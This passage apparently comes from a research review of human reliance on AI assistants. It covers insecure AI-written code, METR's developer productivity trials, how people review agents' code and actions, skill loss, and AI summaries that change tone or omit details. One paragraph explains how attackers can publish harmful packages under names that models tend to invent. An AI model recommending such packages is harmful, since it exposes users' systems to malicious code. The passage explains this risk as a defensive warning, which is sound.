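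Bappy and colleagues grouped the engineers by whether they had started work before, during or after the period when AI assistants became common. They report that this did not reliably predict who caught problems. The groups had only six, four and four people in the coding sessions, with two successes in total, so the study could hardly have detected a difference. The grouping is also doubtful, because the cut-off for the "pre-AI" group was 2022, but three of its six engineers had three years' experience or less.

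The paper's larger claim is that assistants lead engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. The engineers' accounts fit this, but nobody did the tasks without AI, so the sessions can't show that the assistant caused the change. One engineer said he would not have accepted the same output in his job.

### Insecure output and invented packages

How often a model writes insecure code depends heavily on the request. Sandoval and colleagues cite two early tests of Copilot. One found security bugs in 40% of suggestions in situations where such bugs were likely, and the other found certain weaknesses in about 2% of cases on general exercises. Mousavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for security-related tasks misused the security tools. These figures come from older models and from tasks of very different difficulty,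 so none of them can be used as the error rate (1 − p) of a current assistant.

Models also refer to software that doesn't exist. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) lists invented programming interfaces among the commonly reported problems. Invented names are particularly dangerous for packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public collections. If an assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer notices. But in many collections anyone can publish a package, so an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish harmful code under one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the program may run normally.

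The programmer therefore needs to check not only that the package exists, but also who published it and whether other projects use it. None of the user studies above measured how often people install such packages, so they give no estimate of this kind of over-reliance.

### The assistant, overconfidence or the missing instruction

The evidence that assistants themselves make code less secure is weak. It comes mainly from the Stanford experiment, and the later comparisons with Gemini and Copilot found no significant loss of security. Assistants and people working alone both often leave out protections that nobody asked for.

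Developers are often overconfident about the security of their code, with or without AI. In the Gemini experiment, developers without AI rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 out of 7, and the two Gemini groups rated theirs at 5.41 and 5.48. The average solution avoided only about two of the five faults. Mousavi and colleagues found that few developers recognised their code as insecure, and that using Copilot made no significant difference. Overconfidence can explain why faults go unchecked, but none of these experiments changed people's confidence to see whether their code improved.

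There is better evidence that leaving security out of a prompt makes the code less secure, because researchers have tested adding it. Only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot study deliberately mentioned security in their prompts, so Mousavi and colleagues added a request to 38 of the saved conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". On the encrypted-connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption, and 42% of those in which the code did not check the server's name. The researchers didn't test a review request that left out security, so part of the improvement may have come from giving Copilot a second attempt. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code from ChatGPT.

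Assistants sometimes raise security themselves. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined 102 real conversations between developers and ChatGPT that mentioned security, and ChatGPT had brought it up without a direct request in 69 of them. Most of these remarks were general, such as a reminder to keep privacy in mind, and only 14 led the developer to ask more.

Asking an assistant for secure code also has limits. One developer in the Copilot study told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the first code it gave him still accepted any server's certificate as genuine. Copilot corrected this only when he asked it to check again. Another developer asked for a security review of working code and received sensible recommendations, but did not act on them. On the Gmail task, the added request led Copilot to give advice about storing passwords and other secrets, but it did not mention three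 other protections that were missing from every solution. A developer who had never heard of those protections could not have told from Copilot's reply that they were missing.

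## Developers' estimates of AI's help and their review of its code

A programmer can miss a security fault because the program still runs. The time a job takes is much easier to observe, yet developers have misjudged whether an assistant saves them time. This matters for reliance because people decide how much work to give an assistant partly by how much they think it helps.

The main evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks came from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million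 lines of code.

### How the trial worked

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, apart from whatever their search engine used internally.

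Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and an assistant can raise those counts by writing wordier code. METR avoided this by defining each task before randomly choosing whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long the task took. Developers logged their own hours, including time spent on corrections reviewers requested. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but they also happened to be slightly harder. After METR adjusted for this using the developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take, the increase was 19%.

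| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the true effect could have been very small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction in time that the developers believed they had achieved.

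Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe the job would have taken 119 ÷ 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without it. She knows roughly how long she worked because she logged her time, but she overestimates the time she would have needed without AI by about half. She has no record to check that estimate against, because nobody did the same job twice.

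The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, even though they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Their forecasts for single tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with and without AI.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. The first was that the assistant was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the job himself. Two others were the size and complexity of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they required. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model can't learn this from the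 code.

The fourth cause was the developers' own expertise. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. A trial at Google fits this explanation. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a set task in code they had not seen before, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers also used different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

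The fifth possible cause was over-optimism about the assistant. Developers were free to leave it off, so anyone who judged it correctly should have lost little time. They may have kept using it when it didn't help because they believed it did. METR warns that the trial was too small to test any of these causes firmly.

Some features of the experiment may also have contributed to the slowdown. Developers knew they were in a study, and several said this sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. The 44% who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, so perhaps they did more than the task required. But the slowdown was smaller among developers who said their tasks had grown, and it should have been largest among them if extra work were the cause.

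None of this explains why the developers still believed they had been faster with AI. Some found the work less tiring, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time. It can be sensible to accept a small delay in exchange for easier work, but the researchers had asked about time. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, asked Nate Rush, one of the researchers, about the mistaken belief, and Rush said the study does not fully explain it.

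### The slowdown as a finding about early 2025

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

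In February 2026 METR called these data an unreliable signal. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents (assistants that edit files and run commands by themselves) at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

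METR therefore thinks that the experiment missed the people and jobs that AI helps most, and that the true gain was probably larger than the estimates. This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI will speed up. The first trial showed that they could misjudge AI's average effect, but estimating that effect is a different skill from ranking jobs by how much AI will help. METR also relied on conversations with participants in concluding that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. A METR progress report (2026) from the same period describes the acceleration from recent models as "material".

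The 19% slowdown was measured in experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate for current assistants. A copy of METR's *Featured Research* from October 2026 lists no newer randomised trial of productivity, and METR's later figures are mostly self-reported.

The largest of these sources is a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), conducted in early 2026. Their median estimate of the gain in speed from AI was three times, but their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because AI also speeds up low-priority work. A researcher may build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but she might never have built it without AI.

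Some later estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published in November 2026, in which Anthropic staff with the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR cautioned that these informal polls were not conclusive evidence, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*. In the same investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company's progress also depends on things other than each person's output, such as computing power, so the difference between the two figures does not prove that the staff exaggerated.

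### Whether the misjudgement has been shown again

To show the misjudgement again, researchers would have to measure AI's effect and ask the same people to estimate it. In its survey report, METR said it knew of only one field experiment that had done both, its own early 2025 trial, which found the gap of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement in a sample of just 16 people.

Developers can also underestimate an assistant's help, at least on a simple task. In an older laboratory experiment described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), freelancers who used GitHub Copilot finished a short, self-contained task 56% faster but guessed that their productivity had risen by about 35%.

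Reviews find that reported gains tend to exceed measured ones, but these reviews mostly compare different groups of people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) compares a self-reported gain of 50% at Anthropic with the 19% slowdown METR measured, and attributes the difference to the method of measurement alone because both studies used models from 2025. But Anthropic's staff and METR's volunteers were different people doing different work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the apparent benefit depends partly on how researchers measure and report it.

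In METR's survey, seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the trial, which may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious.

Other evidence suggests that developers keep some judgment about tools they like. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with Copilot, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who felt they understood their AI-assisted code better also scored higher on questions about it. That correlation could hold even if everyone overestimated their understanding, just as METR's developers ranked their tasks well but still misjudged how much the assistant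 helped.

Developers may still misjudge how much time current assistants save them, but nobody has shown that they consistently overestimate it. The size of the error in METR's trial may have depended on the tools slowing people down. If a developer believes AI saves her 50% of her time when it now saves 30%, she overestimates its help but is still right to use it.

### Whether people still check the code

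An estimate of time saved also doesn't measure the quality of the code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, one of which is that each line of code is as good as before. Whether it is depends in part on how well people review the code.

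In METR's trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. Agents have since made this harder, because they can change many files before anyone looks. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how they review the code, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The most common method was comparing the code with the requirements (63%), while 56% said they inspect the "diff", a display of the changed lines, and 38% relied on automated tests. People could choose several methods, so the 44% who did not mention diffs may still check in another way.

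About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The answers don't show that checking has declined since METR's trial, because the groups and the questions were different.

*Wu and colleagues* also asked about the agents' actions, such as running a command, reading a file or connecting to the internet. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit them, and 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. That share was 61% among those who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

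Approving an action without a close look is sometimes reasonable. People did this most often when agents connected to the internet (36%), which may often do little harm. It is harder to defend for reading passwords and other sensitive files, where the share was still 21%. People who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more.

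The survey records what people say they do, and its sample may be unusual. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, personal referrals and a paid panel, then discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The remaining respondents may be more careful than the average user.

Over time, some developers also seem to check AI's work less and others more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports on two rounds of questions to developers. By the second round, one said he had been more cautious and checked more facts six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure or invented. Most felt that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code, but reviewing was the only task for which the average answer did not show time saved.

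Some evidence suggests that checking code limits how much software gets finished. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. The use of agents that work alongside the developer was associated with a 741% increase in lines of code, but only a 20% increase in software releases. The researchers attributed the gap to "human bottlenecks". In a survey by the software company GitLab, 85% of respondents said that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, which suggests that people are still reviewing code.

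### Why a flat revert rate proves little

Companies often judge code review by its results. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and colleagues review it and merge it into the main program if they approve. If the change causes trouble, someone may revert (undo) it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) discusses the pressure on this process at a company with a "2x" mandate. Suppose output doubles under such a mandate, while the proportion of changes merged and the proportion later reverted stay the same. A manager might conclude that review works as well as it did before.

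The revert rate, however, counts only the faults that somebody notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo. Let f be the share of merged changes with a serious fault, and s the share of those faults that lead to a revert. If people revert changes only for such faults, the revert rate is

f × s.

If 4% of changes are faulty and half of those are later removed, 2% of all changes are removed as faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, 40 are faulty and 20 of those stay in the program. If hurried reviewers let the faulty share rise to 8% and only a quarter of the faulty changes are removed, the removal rate is still 2%. But if output has also doubled to 2,000 changes, 160 are faulty and 120 of those stay.

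These numbers are invented, but weaker review could plausibly move f and s in opposite directions. People who have not read the code closely let more faults through and are less likely to recognise later where a problem came from. They may also patch a fault instead of reverting the change, and some faults, including many security flaws, can go unnoticed for years. Even if f and s stay the same, doubling the output doubles the number of faults that remain.

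A flat merge rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers already approved most changes, they could stop reading them and the rate would hardly move. A company would learn more by asking a second reviewer to examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting faults and counting how many reviewers catch.

Records of later problems can also show what reverts miss. *Vibe Coding* cites a software vendor's data on 22,000 developers, in which completed tasks rose by about 34%, bugs by 54% and incidents per pull request by 243%. Review time rose by 441%, possibly because reviewers checked changes more closely or because changes waited longer in a queue. The data come from a vendor rather than an experiment, so they can't show how much of these increases AI caused.

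### How often developers reject an agent's advice

Agents also review code that people propose. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 review comments that three agents had left on 341 open-source projects. People had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

The share of comments left unresolved, about 29% overall, is not the share of advice that developers rejected. "Resolved" means only that someone closed the discussion, which a developer can do without changing any code. The researchers read the replies to 470 unresolved comments and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114 cases, explained that the code was deliberately written that way in 112, and explained that the agent was wrong in 67. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had a reply, so it is unknown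 why most were left unresolved. The rate also varies widely between settings, since an earlier study that the paper cites found that 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved.

The replies show that some developers evaluate the advice and can say what is wrong with it. They had an advantage over someone reviewing an agent's code, because the agent was commenting on a change that they or their colleagues had proposed, in a project they knew. The researchers did not establish which comments were correct, so it is unclear whether the developers rejected the right ones. The best predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included code that the developer could apply directly. Such comments may have been more useful, or only easier to accept.

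## Whether relying on AI weakens the skill needed to check it

Developers can often say what is wrong with an agent's advice because they know the project, largely from having written its code. Checking an assistant's output takes skill that people gain through practice, but an assistant can do the work that would have given them that practice. People who rely on AI now may therefore be worse at catching its mistakes later, when agents may be writing even more of the code.

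In the formulas above, this would be a fall in d, the chance that a check finds an error. If people check everything, the share of answers with an error that gets through is

(1 − p) × (1 − d).

Suppose an assistant's accuracy rises from 90% to 98% while its users' chance of catching an error falls from 60% to 30%. The share of answers with an uncaught error still drops, from 4% to 1.4%. A loss of skill therefore matters most where assistants improve slowly, or where one missed error can do serious harm.

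### Skill, practice and what AI replaces

Some checks require skill, such as noticing that code lacks a security protection, while others require almost none, such as looking up a date. But even skilled people can check poorly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research in which wrong AI advice led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to make more wrong diagnoses than they made without advice, often because they monitored their own reasoning or the system poorly.

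The link between practice and skill is well established, though some practice is more useful than others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence and describes "desirable difficulties". What people learn often lasts longer when practice feels hard because they have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. An assistant can remove this effort, but it can also give explanations, which people learn from too.

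Developers report that AI has replaced some, but not all, of their practice. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), when they use AI they less often search documentation or step through code with a debugger, a tool that runs a program line by line. They also more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they report practically no change in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems independently.

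### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant is available. They ran the experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

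Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A random half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it is probably nearer 15 percentage points than 17, because the paper gives it as 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The group without AI scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task.

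Random assignment did not balance the groups perfectly. Six people in the group without AI had full marks on an earlier test of related concepts, compared with three in the AI group, which may explain a little of the gap. Adjusting for how fast people completed a warm-up task hardly changed the result.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which come closest to testing the skill of checking an assistant's code. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves. Their explanation fits the data, but they had not planned to analyse the question types separately.

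They also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
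| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better or more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. If so, they might have scored well above 69% without AI, which would mean that using it lowered their scores. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, so typing alone does not seem to build the skill.

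The experiment gave people little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The AI group learned less of a new skill, which is a different kind of harm from an expert losing a skill they already had.

### Help on demand with logic puzzles

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied both access to help and its price. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by arranging six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. In the middle phase, two of the three groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth $0.15, and each request for help cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18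 in the other.

The researchers randomised the price of help, and people made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high price. The evidence for this difference is weak because it rests on a lenient one-sided test and a 10% threshold. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help. This is the experiment's best evidence that cheap help slowed learning. However, the high-price group took only 87 seconds, so having some help available did no visible harm.

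The finding about people who asked for help is less certain. Once the help was gone, they placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for the other participants, 42 of whom had no help button and 33 of whom had one but never pressed it. People who found the puzzles hard had more reason to press the button, so they might have done worse in the last phase anyway.

The researchers therefore built a statistical model that accounted for each person's starting ability. In this model, the number of requests for help had no relation to how much people improved, but the share of time they spent on a puzzle before first asking did predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work over the 20 minutes went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The estimate was only just distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask, so it doesn't prove that waiting before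 asking improves learning.

The help also differed from a chatbot's in that it was always right, so there was nothing to check, and it never explained why an object belonged where it did.

### Practice records from Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a chess-style rating. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished AI use that replaces practice from AI use that supports it. A student who pastes a problem into a chatbot can submit the working code it writes without practising. She still gets practice if she writes her own solution, asks the chatbot why it is too slow, and then fixes it herself.

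Yao models skill as z = L(e, a), where e is effort in practice and a is use of AI. He assumes that L(0, a) = 0, so using AI builds no skill without effort. He also assumes that AI makes effort more productive, which is optimistic because a hint that comes too early could make an hour of effort less useful.

The website does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs that AI use might leave in practice records: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. He then compared users who appeared in the finals of two international contests with users who did not. Those contests ban AI, supervise their finals in person and admit people through qualifying rounds.

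Among users who did not appear in these finals, those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved less after ChatGPT's release. They gained about 18 fewer rating points for each standard deviation increase in the pattern, roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among finalists. In one of the contests, finalists who had started competing after GitHub Copilot appeared did slightly better if their practice had become more AI-like. Their teams solved about 0.12 more problems for each standard deviation of change, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.055).

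Yao proposes that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice, so the AI-like pattern among finalists mostly reflects the use of AI to support practice. This would explain all three results, but he inferred the filtering rather than observing it. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, who may protect them from bad habits.

The pattern may not reflect AI use at all. Established users did not change their habits when ChatGPT came out. Newer users differed from older ones mainly on fairly hard problems, not on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to supply a correct first attempt. Outside the finals, users whose own practice became more AI-like did not improve less than others. The records are consistent with the idea that replacing practice slows learning, but also with a change in who joins the website.

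### Experiments with losses and experiments with gains

In the experiments covered by Fan's review, the effects of AI on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one trial, Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with standard GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those using standard GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam. Those using the hint version scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. Because the researchers randomised the type of help, the trial is better evidence for the value of hints than comparisons of people who chose how to use AI.

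People can do worse on their own after only minutes of using an AI assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve fraction problems. They gave some of them an assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the difference. These adults could already do simple fractions, so those who had used the assistant may have done worse more because they had missed a warm-up or lost patience than because they had lost skill.

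In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who mainly asked for explanations and faded among those who had AI write for them, but again the students had chosen how to use it.

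The Trio experiment may have had a different result because programmers who let AI write the code skipped the activity that taught them the library. Students who spent less time writing reported spending more of their time reading and searching, and their test covered what they had read. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in participants, pay and pressure to finish quickly.

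Fan points out that none of the experiments randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. Researchers can assign an interface that gives hints, but a student can still keep asking until it gives the answer. The review is also narrative, and Fan chose the studies by following citations and running targeted searches, without grading their quality. It provides stronger evidence that results vary than it does for any average effect.

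### Why short experiments can't show long-term loss

A quiz taken minutes after a task measures what people remember at that moment, so an hour-long experiment can't show whether the difference would shrink or grow over time. Some of it may fade, as more than 40% of the gain did within a week in Contractor and Reyes' experiment. A programmer who learned little about Trio in half an hour might also catch up once her job required it. Or she might skip the practice again each time she uses a new library, so that small losses add up over years.

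Longer studies have also had mixed results. Yao cites research on colonoscopy in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. This is closer to an expert losing a skill, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses eleven quarters of records from a commercial learning platform and reports that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less after ChatGPT's release. It also lacked random assignment. By contrast, call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it.

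In a three-month randomised experiment with patent lawyers, also cited by Yao, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. AI may have helped some of them learn and replaced learning for others.

Fan calls the missing evidence the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use cover millions of conversations, mostly with people who already have a stock of skill, but don't show what anyone can do without AI. Experiments measure how skill forms, but in about a thousand people at most. Fan proposes linking students' chat records, with their consent, to tests of unaided ability at the start, soon after use and again later, including new kinds of problems. A parallel experiment would randomly assign people to assistants that give either answers,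 hints or feedback.

Such a study would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than those in many short experiments. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people in each of two groups, but detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 in each.

Tests without AI would not measure how well people check an assistant while using it, which is part of the original argument. Someone who has forgotten how to write a function from memory might still notice an error in one. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in the assistant's output at the beginning and end of the study and counting how many errors participants catch each time.

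## Reading an AI summary instead of the source

Planting errors in AI output is a good way to test how well people check it if a skilled person can find the errors from the output alone, as with a bug in a function. Readers of a summary often can't do this. They may know enough about the subject to spot an unlikely claim, but they can only catch a plausible mistake by checking the source, and people ask for summaries so that they don't have to read the source.

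In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, c is the time a full check takes. For a summary, a full check means reading the source, so c is the time the reader hoped to save. A tenant who reads her whole lease to check a summary of it saves no time. She can check a stated notice period in seconds by searching the lease. But if the summary leaves out a clause that makes her pay for repairs, she has no reason from the summary to search for "repairs". Links beside each statement have the same limit, because they cover only what the summary includes.

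Writing style does little to help readers tell AI summaries from human ones. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise the abstracts (opening summaries) of research papers. A person had written some of them, a language model had written others from the full paper, and the model had edited the rest. Participants who had to guess couldn't reliably tell which were which, although they were confident in their guesses. Readers who want to read AI summaries more carefully than human ones may therefore need the summaries to be labelled.

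### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a short report reads: "In a trial with 40 office workers, a daily stretching routine slightly reduced back pain. Three people stopped because stretching made their pain worse." A summary could mislead in four ways.

| Fault | Misleading summary | What a reader must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Stretching slightly reduced back pain in 40 office workers, who also slept better." | Search the report for "sleep" or "slept" |
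| Omission | "Stretching slightly reduced back pain in 40 office workers." | Read the report to the end |
| Overgeneralisation | "Stretching reduces back pain." | Look up who took part and how large the effect was |
| Changed tone | "Office workers found welcome relief from back pain in stretching." | Compare the wording with the report's |

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing detail would have changed what the reader thinks or does. Careful people can disagree about whether a detail matters that much, which makes omissions harder to count than made-up details. A summary can also influence readers by changing the tone of the source without stating anything false, for example by making a product sound better than its reviews do.

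### How often models change the tone

In July 2025, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how often AI summaries changed the tone of their sources (*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*). Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and a fifth, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in an average of 21.86% of cases across the eight combinations of model and text type, with rates ranging from 14.5% to 34.5%.

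The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives 26.42%. The whole increase comes from two newer models that the researchers added, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, whose four rates average 35.5%. This doesn't show that summaries are getting worse in general. The study tested six models, GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, most of them small. None was a leading assistant even in 2025.

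In the July data, only about 1.5% of summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative one positive. Most of the other label changes were to or from neutral. Among the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models toned down praise more often than they added it.

Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on a review and its summary, it would label up to 15% of pairs differently even when the tone had not changed. Three of the four original models had rates close to that on reviews, from 14.5% to 16%. Labelling errors probably account for less than 15%, because a review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

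A peer reviewer objected that the study had no comparison with human summaries, so nobody could tell whether people would have changed the tone less often. Alessa and colleagues agreed, but replied that people could not write as many summaries as companies need from models. They thought the relevant question was whether the models' rates are acceptable. That is a reasonable answer for a company deciding whether to display AI summaries, but a shopper may be able to read a few reviews herself instead.

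The researchers also looked for summaries that favoured the beginning of a text. In the paper's first version, 5.94% of summaries resembled the opening third of the source more closely than the middle third by a set margin. In the published version, 10.12% did. This is the study's closest measure of omission, since such a summary could miss a serious complaint from a customer who began with praise. But favouring the beginning does not always make a summary bad. The researchers argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, and the academic who oversaw the peer review replied that summaries would then be pointless.

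The study's often-quoted hallucination rate of about 60% comes from a separate test, unrelated to summaries, in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true.

The direction of the change depends on the models and the texts. *Soft Deception by Design*, a slide deck on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries made hotel reviews sound more positive, raising sentiment scores by up to 0.4 for bad hotels and 0.2 for good ones. If that is right, guests who read only the summaries would see less difference between good and bad hotels than the reviews describe.

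### Overgeneralised science and faulty news answers

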